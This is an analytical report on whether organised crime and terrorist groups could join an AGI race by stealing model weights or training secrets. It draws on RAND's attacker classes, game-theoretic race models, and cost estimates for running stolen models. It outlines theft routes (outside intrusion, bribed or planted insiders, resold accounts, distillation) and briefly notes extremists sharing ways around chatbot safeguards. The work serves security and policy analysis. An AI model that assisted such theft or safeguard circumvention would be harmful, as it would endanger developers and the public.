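# Organised crime and terrorist groups in a race to artificial general intelligence: infiltration, theft and protection

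## Why criminals and terrorists count as possible entrants in an AGI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No test for it is generally accepted. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, using tests that psychologists give to people. An AGI race is a competition to build such a system first, in which competitors may cut safety work to go faster. Most writing about the race is about companies and governments. A smaller literature, about ten years old, also covers non-state actors, meaning groups or people who act without a government's direction. The main examples are criminal organisations and terrorist groups.

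The companies leading the race have begun to complain about its pace. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that OpenAI wanted someone to slow it down. Six days later, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written by Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Meanwhile, the race concentrates much valuable material in a few laboratories, and a criminal or terrorist group that could never match their research might still try to steal some of it.

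### What a laboratory has that a group could take

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has published two studies of how outsiders and employees might steal this material. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND focused on the weights because they are the result of everything that makes a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) hard to build: training data, methods and compute (chips and processing time). A thief who copies the weights avoids that work, but still needs the model's architecture, the structure the developer fixes before training, and enough compute to run the model. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

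The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so a laboratory has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorised copy. The architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights. Laboratories have less exclusive control over training data, which they often scrape from public sources or buy from commercial suppliers.

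Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, code and findings that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts them into techniques for training a model, improving it after training, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. Through such advances, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

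A criminal group would probably find stolen weights and post-training methods directly useful, and a recipe for a very large training run useful mainly as something to sell. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A training method can improve successive generations of models, but, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, only for someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. A group that lacks these could sell the method to a better-equipped buyer. It could also look for secret post-training techniques that take fewer resources to use, since small teams, or even individuals, can apply some of them to models that anyone may download.

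### Rogue actors in the early literature

Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a malevolent AI on purpose. They include armies, governments, corporations, "black hat" hackers out to steal or destroy, doomsday cults, and criminals who want an artificial proxy to take the risk and responsibility for them. The paper gives each a one-line motive without a supporting case, and describes the list as far from complete. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought secrecy more dangerous overall than open-source code, because a closed project can hide what it is doing. But they conceded that freely available code might let groups without much technical skill turn a safe system into a harmful one, a problem that has since grown more pressing.

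A year later, the AI Roadmap Institute, founded by the Czech AI company GoodAI, held a workshop in Prague to map the race itself. Six people took part on 29 May 2017, and *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The participants expected the first general system to give its owner a decisive lead, and feared that developers would neglect "lengthy and tedious" safety work to get that lead. They listed who might take part in the race and what they might do. The possible entrants included rogue actors alongside companies, governments, investors and religious groups. The actions included espionage, and the ways of intervening in the race included theft and "going undercover". One chart started from the moment when a company first has an AGI and traced what could follow from the decisions of the main players, including the rogue actor.

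The inventory did not estimate the probability of any of this. Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote that people who doubt that AGI is near may misjudge the risk that a rogue actor will deploy unsafe AGI. They also presumed that even a malignant actor would at least want to avoid harming itself. That presumption fits a criminal business fairly well, but not the doomsday cults on the 2016 list.

*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) discussed rogue actors under a separate heading, alongside states and corporations. It argued that because Google and other technology companies had started to give away their machine-learning tools, individuals and small groups with no national or corporate agenda could, in principle, develop powerful systems themselves. Nobody would oversee this "homebrewed AI", and its makers would have no shared view of how to design it or what goals to give it. Some might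 ignore safety. Others might intend harm, and the paper cited terrorist groups that had used commercially available drones for guerrilla warfare.

The obvious objection is that such groups could not afford to develop an AGI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy raised it themselves and answered that a lack of resources was "far from clear", and that it might be unwise to presume any such obstacle insurmountable. This shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, but they gave no estimate of what an AGI would cost and named no group that was close to affording one. Their argument relies mostly on analogies, which support the narrower claim that such groups can adapt existing technology, as the drone groups did when they bought and modified a finished product.

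The other analogy was WannaCry, the ransomware that locked Windows computers around the world in May 2017. The paper cited early signs that its makers were poorly organised, and asked readers to imagine an AGI in place of the ransomware. The US government has since blamed WannaCry on North Korea, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, who has not stood trial. If the charge is right, a state-linked group (one that a government runs, pays or tolerates) carried out the attack, so it is poor evidence of what amateurs can do unaided.

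A less prominent point in the paper has held up better. The paper noted that an AGI would be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies. A group that can copy a system does not need the resources to invent it, and the paper called for research on how to stop unauthorised copying.

### A large project or a small group

Whether a small group could invent AGI was already in dispute. At a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, fourteen participants set out pairs of opposed assumptions about the race, which Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership recorded. One assumption was that AGI will take a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure. The participants set two others against it. The first was that a few key insights will be decisive and that a small group could supply them, as Google Search came from outside the established companies of its day. The second was that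 small groups can add their own insights to the existing work of bigger ones. The participants did not settle the question. They also listed, as an open problem, how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target.

Spending since then has followed the first assumption. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Homebrewed AI exists too, but in a form closer to the second counter-assumption. It is built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched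 the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers more often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

The four-month figure may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect. If so, the real lag might be nearer eight months than four. That is still short, and the models are good enough for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the same coding and multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

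A criminal or terrorist group in 2026 can run a strong AI system on its own computers without having made any of the discoveries behind it. That alone hardly puts it in a race to AGI. A group that relies on published weights stays months behind the leaders and gets only what developers choose to publish. To catch up, it would have to discover something new itself or steal something a laboratory has not published. Stealing looks much cheaper, and how plausible it is depends on what kind of operation the group can mount.

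### RAND's five attacker classes

RAND divides attacks on AI laboratories into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures are the rough upper end of each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What else the attackers have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
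| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million; far less for an insider | The ten: major attack infrastructure, no access. The insider: real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
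| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND consulted experts to define the classes, and for the study as a whole it interviewed 32 people from national security, information security and AI companies. The numbers are therefore informed judgements, and RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum. The classes apply to operations, so one organisation can appear in more than one class. For example, a skilled gang is running an OC2 operation when it launches the same attack on thousands of targets, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one laboratory.

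Most of the groups that matter here fall into RAND's OC3 class, which includes many of the world's best-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A criminal syndicate has tools, staff and money but must first gain access, whereas a senior researcher with a grudge may have no hacking skill but already has permission to open the files. RAND groups these attackers together because robust protection against each takes a comparable investment, even though the protective measures only partly overlap. SL3, the security level RAND designed to stop most OC3 attackers, therefore combines the measures against all of them.

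A class defined by the cost of defence is convenient for a laboratory's security team, but it does not show that its members are equally skilled or equally likely to attack. The case for including criminals is stronger than the case for including terrorists. *Securing AI Model Weights* includes only "well-resourced" terrorist organisations in OC3 and names none in the definition. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of attackers who might secretly tamper with a model, describes terrorist groups as politically motivated but currently short of resources. It leaves financially motivated criminals off its list of likely tamperers because they would earn more by stealing weights or committing ordinary crimes such as ransomware attacks. Some state-linked groups also steal for money, but when a government lends such a group its infrastructure and legal cover, the operation belongs in OC4, well above what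 a syndicate can manage alone.

An OC3 group has four routes to an advanced model. First, it can build one, either from scratch or on top of an open-weight model, though $1 million would not go far towards building from scratch when GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Second, it can break in from outside and copy weights or research files. Third, it can infiltrate a laboratory by bribing or threatening someone who works there, or by candidate placement, which means getting its own person hired. An employee can also steal this way alone, without a group behind them. Fourth, it can use a model's abilities without taking the weights, through ordinary, stolen or resold accounts, or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to combine several techniques. For example, an employee's password might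 let in hackers on another continent, who might then sell what they find to someone with the chips to run it.

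## What such groups would gain, and how their entry would change the race

The weights of a frontier model have no fixed price on the criminal market because their value depends on what the holder can do with them. A ransomware gang would use them very differently from a doomsday sect.

### What criminals could do with a stolen model

A gang could use a stolen model in its own frauds and break-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that reputational, legal and commercial pressures give developers a reason to be careful, but a gang would feel none of them. However, a gang can already strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at no risk, and a stolen model is an advantage only until open models catch up with it. That advantage may be small for fraud, because producing a convincing fake invoice does not require the best model, but it is probably larger for finding unknown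 flaws in software.

The gang could also sell the weights to a better-equipped buyer, who would save the cost of training a model. That saving could matter less in a scenario from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), in which the compute used to train frontier models levels off while the compute used to run them grows a hundredfold. The weights would then be worth only the cost of training a similar model, which has been falling about fourfold a year. Running the stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than training it did. That expense matters most to a buyer who wants to compete with the developer for customers. A gang that runs the model for a few carefully chosen break-ins would pay much less.

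A gang that has stolen a model's weights could extort money from the developer without needing any chips, by threatening to publish the weights or sell them to a rival. How much the developer would pay depends on how much it would lose if the weights were published, and on whether it believes the thieves will delete their copy, since they cannot prove that they have.

Finally, a gang could steal to order for a rival company or a government, so it would not have to find a buyer. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement in political violence. Hybrid threat actors, the agency's term for those who aim to destabilise a country through persistent disruption, use proxies to commit terrorist offences. The proxies may not know the larger purpose, and their employers can treat them as expendable. A gang hired to copy a model might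 likewise know little about its client. If the client is a government, the gang counts as a state-linked group for that job.

Nobody knows which of these would be most profitable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of what a thief has earned from one.

### Political aims, apocalyptic aims and harm for its own sake

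Many terrorist groups have limited aims, such as gaining territory, freeing prisoners or making an army withdraw. They would use a powerful model for planning, propaganda or hacking, or as a threat in bargaining. Such a group has some reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it has supporters to protect and hopes to survive, but this may not restrain it if it is about to lose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that a military or terrorist organisation in a development race would deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

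An apocalyptic group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, may want the catastrophe itself. It would then have little reason to do the safety work that slows a laboratory down. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that some groups have the stated objective of seeing superintelligent AI replace humanity as the dominant entity, and that someone might deliberately release a rogue AI for ideological reasons. He names no group and cites no attempt. A person who wanted this might not resemble a terrorist in any other way, and could have the skills to work at a laboratory.

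A forum post, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, argues that terrorists are less of a worry than people who value hurting others for its own sake, such as the kind of person who becomes a mass shooter. Its author reasons that most terrorists want political change, and that if they controlled an AGI they could impose that change and then stop. Someone who values hurting others would have no reason to stop. The author guesses that there is a one in eight chance of such a person taking over the world, assuming that AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level. This estimate gives a probability of one half to each of three conditions: such a person exists, gets the code for an AGI, and uses it to seize control before anyone else does.

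Commenters on the post questioned how many people want to cause as much suffering as possible. One argued that anyone who wanted this, and would make great personal sacrifices to achieve it, already had far more effective means than a shooting, and that such people are probably very rare because we do not see those means used. Another cited research for the US Department of Justice, which found that mass shooters almost always had a violent and traumatic background, a short period of crisis and ready access to firearms, and hardly ever an abstract wish to maximise harm. The post's author conceded the point about mass shooters, but replied that among eight billion people a single determined sadist might be enough.

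The second dispute was about the means of getting hold of an AGI. A commenter with no hacking skills estimated the odds of doing it through personal connections. That would take a meeting with the head of a leading company (1 per cent), years of winning his trust (0.5 per cent), his company getting to AGI first (2 per cent) and then a successful betrayal (5 per cent), which multiply to one in 20 million. The commenter thought that total dedication might raise the odds to one in 10,000. The author answered that a motivated person could learn to hack, and that people with such motives might have decades to prepare. Both the one in eight and the one in 20 million come from multiplying guesses, and they differ too widely for the method to be reliable.

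Police evidence partly supports the post's claim that such people exist. Europol describes "nihilistic violent extremism" as increasingly visible in 2025. Some perpetrators were driven by violence for its own sake, and others wanted to hasten the collapse of society. Many come from decentralised online communities such as the Com network, one branch of which carries out ransomware attacks, so an appetite for cruelty and some hacking ability exist in the same circles. But Europol also found that members often lacked a coherent goal and that status was a key motive. Such people seem poorly suited to a patient, months-long operation against one laboratory.

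The post is least convincing where it treats terrorists as fairly safe holders of an AGI. It assumes that they could control the system and that their political programme would be tolerable once in force. A group that skips safety work may lose control of the system, and the damage would then depend very little on what the group wanted. A sadist would be worse than a terrorist group if both could control an AGI perfectly, but a political organisation with money and members is much more likely to get one.

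### When theft would pay

A simple rule makes the criminal's choice easier to examine. Let p be the chance that the theft succeeds, V the value of what the group gets, C the cost of trying, q the chance of being caught and L the loss if caught. The group should attempt the theft if

pV − C − qL > A

where A is what the same people could make from their best alternative.

Suppose that p is 5 per cent, V is $100 million, C is $1 million, q is 30 per cent and L is $10 million. These numbers are illustrative, although C is the budget that RAND assumes for an operation by a criminal syndicate. The expected takings are 5 per cent of $100 million, or $5 million. The expected loss from being caught is 30 per cent of $10 million, or $3 million. Subtracting that loss and the $1 million cost leaves an expected gain of $1 million.

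That gain disappears if p falls to 4 per cent, and at 3 per cent the group expects to lose $1 million. The gain is just as sensitive to V. If the value of the weights fell fourfold, as the cost of training a similar model has done each year, the same attempt would lose $2.75 million on average. The rule is also based only on averages. In nineteen attempts out of twenty the group would spend its $1 million and get nothing, and few gangs can make twenty attempts.

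What the group could earn from ransomware instead matters even more. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransomware payments in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. The largest payment publicly known by then was $75 million, to a gang called Dark Angels. Many groups share the total, so it does not show what one crew of ten would earn in a few months. But a ransomware gang can attack many companies at once, and it does not have to look for a buyer because it tries to sell each victim's data back to the victim. If ten skilled people could clear $3 million that way in the time they would need to steal a laboratory's weights, p would have to exceed 7 per cent before the laboratory became the better target. A gang that wants money therefore has a good reason to leave the AI companies alone, at least until someone has shown that stolen weights sell.

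If a government's protection lowers a gang's q to 5 per cent, the gain in the example rises from $1 million to $3.5 million. An employee who can already open the files has almost no C and a much higher p, but may have more to lose.

Terrorists do not measure V in dollars, and some are willing to die, so the threat of prison may deter them little. With L at zero, the example gives $4 million. Some groups may also have enough money. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) describes how Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaida affiliate in West Africa, kidnapped a member of a Gulf state's royal family in September 2025. The ransom was reportedly about $50 million, which would pay for fifty operations at the example's $1 million each. But it also shows how profitable JNIM's existing business is, and a group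 that wants fear and publicity can be nearly certain of getting some of both from an ordinary attack, which is cheap.

### What terrorists use, and what they use AI for

Scholars of terrorism have long noticed that terrorist groups prefer familiar weapons. Bruce Hoffman, an American historian of terrorism, described terrorists as radical in their politics but conservative in their operations. New weapons often fail, and a group that depends on its reputation can tolerate few failures. By this reasoning, a terrorist group would be very unlikely to spend months trying to steal an AI model.

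European figures fit the pattern. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, according to Europol. Fifteen were stabbings, eleven bombings, seven arson and five shootings. Lone actors carried out twelve of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. These numbers are weaker evidence about organisations, because lone attackers could not have mounted an operation against a laboratory anyway. Their choice of weapon is therefore a poor guide to what al-Qaida or Islamic State would do with a team and a budget.

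Drones are the main recent exception, and organisations do use them. The UN team that monitors Islamic State and al-Qaida for the Security Council recorded seven drone attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province between January and October 2025, up from one in 2024. The group bought parts commercially and assembled the drones itself. Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen worked on increasing the range and payload of commercial drones. Europol also noted interest in drones and 3D-printed weapons among extremists in Europe.

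The spread of drones among terrorist groups gives little reason to expect them to break into a laboratory for a better AI model than they can download. Drones are cheap, easy to buy and proven on other battlefields. Even for Islamic State West Africa Province, the seven drone attacks were less than 2 per cent of the more than 500 attacks it carried out in those ten months. Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own chemical weapons, is the more worrying exception, because it was willing to pay for research with an uncertain result.

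So far, official assessments describe the use of existing AI products. Europol's report for 2025 lists their use to make propaganda images, audio and video, to help with recruitment through chatbots, and to do preliminary research for attacks. Users also shared ways around the safeguards of commercial tools. The year before, Europol noted an unprecedented use of generative AI in extremist propaganda, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*.

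UN monitors, using information up to mid-December 2025, similarly found that terrorist groups had become better at using AI, mainly in propaganda, but that this "did not represent a step change in capability". Al-Shabaab, in Somalia, also used AI along with encrypted messaging to avoid interception. Al-Qaida and Islamic State both appealed to computer experts to join them, and in August 2025 an established hacker group called Cyber Jihad Movement pledged allegiance to al-Qaida's de facto leader. These appeals come closer than anything else in the UN report to a step towards a serious hacking operation, but they also suggest that the two movements lack the people they want.

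*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most published in 2025, to examine how security services see the terrorist threat. It found that the threat had persisted without fundamentally changing.

Later evidence from 2026 points to wider use. In August, an official told the UN Security Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI as they operated across borders (United Nations, 2026). Late that month, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it, but this is unproven. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a study of terrorists' use of chatbots by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands, opens with the case.

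*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2 December 2026), the newest account, goes further than the others. It reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into combat and its day-to-day operations. It is therefore out of date to say that terrorist groups use AI only for propaganda. But using AI in combat is still a long way from competing to build it, and nothing in the UN or Europol assessments suggests that a terrorist group has tried to steal a frontier model.

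### A race with a hostile team in it

How one more competitor affects a race depends on how the others respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later literature starts from. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

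Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, those cases have probability 1/n, so the loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

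With μ set at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

A third team therefore increases the danger even if it is no more hostile than the first two, and each extra team adds more danger when the teams are more hostile to one another. The one exception is that more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

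The model does not fully fit a criminal or terrorist group. It assumes that all teams have the same enmity and draw their capabilities from the same range. It also gives every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this amounts to assuming a disaster hurts all teams equally. But an apocalyptic group would see the disaster as a success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival winning, but leave them outside the paper's scope.

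Suppose a laboratory has a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.7, so its score is 0.3. A group that has stolen part of the laboratory's work has a capability of 0.4 but takes no precautions, so its score is 0.4. The group wins, and in this model a disaster is then certain. If the laboratory anticipated this, it could stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level below 0.6, which would raise its chance of causing a disaster from 30 per cent to more than 40. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that those who are ready to abandon safety may win the race, so the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone.

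A profit-seeking gang, by contrast, wants money and may hardly care who builds AGI, so its enmity could be close to zero. It would do its damage by selling a leading team's work to a team that had been too far behind to affect the race.

Theft could make the leader less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3. If a theft narrows the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss theft, but this follows directly from their formula.

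Spying also adds information, and in this model knowledge of capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capabilities, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. The risk rises because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to cut corners to stay ahead.

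The capability of 0.4 is the weak point in applying this model to criminals and terrorists. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a single number, but a real team also needs compute and engineers, and stealing a model file provides neither. A group that can run a stolen model but cannot improve it has a dangerous tool but is not competing to build AGI.

### Whether easy theft slows the race or adds to the danger

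If thieves can take a new model as soon as it exists, being first to build it is worth less. *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security might therefore speed up the race. It compares two extremes. Hardly anyone would pay to train a model that anyone could steal, because it would bring no profit or military advantage. But if theft were impossible, whoever got to AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous.

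The post points out that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, even though states could almost certainly steal from the leading laboratories and organised criminals possibly could. One likely explanation is that much of a model's commercial value cannot be stolen along with its weights. A thief also needs the chips to serve millions of users, and cannot openly sell a stolen product to law-abiding companies. The post leaves misuse out of its argument, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone whose main worry is misuse.

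*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies a similar argument to governments, using a table of payoffs for two rivals in which only the order of the numbers matters. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each is tempted to race. The paper lowers the 4 to 3, partly because AI companies cannot stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, which makes a decisive lead hard to keep. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. This argument holds only for thieves skilled enough to use the model and improve it, which includes some states but few gangs.

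*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which appeared in November, gives a more detailed model of laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the central scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that sets the pace to suit all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast.

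In Gan's model, the laboratories would slow to the 69-month pace without any rule if each published its findings about capabilities at once, because none could get ahead by hurrying. If every laboratory instantly stole everything from every other, the effect would be nearly the same. But Gan notes that even voluntary publication can fail to slow the race, since a delay gives the discoverer a head start, research that stays private revives the competition, and foreign rivals also benefit from what the laboratories publish. Real theft has all of these problems to a greater degree. It is slow and partial, and the thief has no reason to share what it takes with the victim's other rivals.

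A gang that steals from one laboratory and sells to one buyer would therefore not end the race, and might add a competitor to it if the buyer has its own chips. In Gan's model, adding a fourth laboratory raises the share of compute that each laboratory spends on capability research from 50 to 95 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent. This assumes that the number of laboratories does not affect the total danger at a given pace. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, the others may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

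A terrorist group would do even less to weaken the incentive to race. It would take no customers from the developer, so investors would lose little from the theft. It might even encourage a laboratory to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer races because it believes that its rivals are less careful and that a catastrophe is more likely if one of them gets there first. Developers who reason this way have other companies in mind, but an armed group with a stolen model would give them a far stronger justification for racing.

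## What it takes to build a frontier model, run a stolen one or improve it

Many criminal organisations could run a stolen model. Hardly any could afford to build one of the same quality, or to keep a stolen one level with the leaders for long. In rough orders of magnitude, the tasks compare as follows:

| | Building a frontier model | Running one copy of a stolen model | Keeping a stolen model competitive |
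|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and probably billions | $300,000 to $1.4 million for chips | Billions of dollars a year |
| Chips | Tens or hundreds of thousands | 8 to 40 | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
| Skilled people | Hundreds of researchers and engineers | A few good engineers | Hundreds of researchers and engineers |
| Secrecy | Very hard, because the site uses as much power as a town | Fairly easy, in one room with a strong power supply | Very hard, for the same reason as building |

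### Building a frontier model

Developers rarely publish what a single model cost to train, so the best recent figures are for whole companies. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate the company spends about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so no single model costs $40 billion. But if one model's final training run took 2 per cent of that annual spending, it would cost $800 million, about ten times what GPT-4 reportedly cost.

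The final training run is only part of the expense. Researchers first test their ideas in many smaller runs, and most of the ideas fail. A newcomer would have to repeat much of that work because laboratories keep many of their findings secret.

The cost of hardware is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, one gigawatt can power about 670,000 chips. A frontier model may not need that many, and a group could rent chips rather than buy them. Renting 50,000 chips for three months, at an illustrative $3 an hour each, would still cost about $330 million, and the provider would want to know who the customer was.

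Even large, legitimate companies struggle to assemble this much hardware. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some criminal industries take in enough money to pay such bills. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that scams by criminal groups based in Southeast Asia caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). The office puts annual sales of illicit drugs in the region and nearby countries at up to $109 billion. But these totals are for whole industries. Hundreds of scam compounds share the scam money, and they have to pay workers, money launderers and corrupt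 officials. If the largest syndicate took a twentieth of the lower estimate for scams, it would have about $4.4 billion a year before expenses. That might pay for a training run, but not for a laboratory that has to repeat the run every few months.

Terrorist organisations are much poorer. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in at most $1.9 billion in 2014, when it taxed a large population and sold oil from territory it has since lost. The ransom of about $50 million that JNIM reportedly received in 2025 was huge for an armed group in West Africa, but it would have covered only about 11 hours of Anthropic's recent spending on compute.

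Even a rich syndicate would have to recruit hundreds of specialists who can earn very high salaries legally. It would also have to keep them quiet for a year or more while they worked at a site using so much electricity that the local power company would almost certainly notice. A front company might solve some of these problems, because its staff would not have to know who owned it. No non-state group is known to have tried to build a frontier model from scratch, and the cost alone makes it very unlikely that one could at today's prices.

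### Running a stolen model

The memory that a model's weights take up is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is a convenient example because its size is public. It has a trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte

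Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI accelerator (a chip designed for this kind of work), has 141 gigabytes of memory. The 1,000 gigabytes of weights therefore need eight accelerators, which is how many a standard server holds. Together the eight have 1,128 gigabytes, leaving 128 for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations at once. This is tight, and Moonshot recommended sixteen accelerators for very long inputs. A group could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter and fit them on four accelerators, usually with some loss of quality.

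Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters to produce each word or part of a word. But different words use different parameters, so the whole model has to be in memory. A group running it therefore buys most of the chips for their memory rather than their speed.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. At an illustrative $35,000 each, eight would cost $280,000, plus the rest of the server. Renting eight at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $17,500 a month. The server and its cooling would draw around 12 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens, so a group could hide it in an ordinary commercial building. These costs fit within the $1 million that RAND allows for a criminal syndicate's operation, with money left over for the theft itself.

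Developers of the best closed models do not publish their size, but these models may be several times larger. A 5-terabyte model would need 36 accelerators, which in practice means five servers with 40 accelerators in total. The chips would cost $1.4 million. That is too much for RAND's typical syndicate but cheap for a ransomware gang that has just received a payment in the tens of millions.

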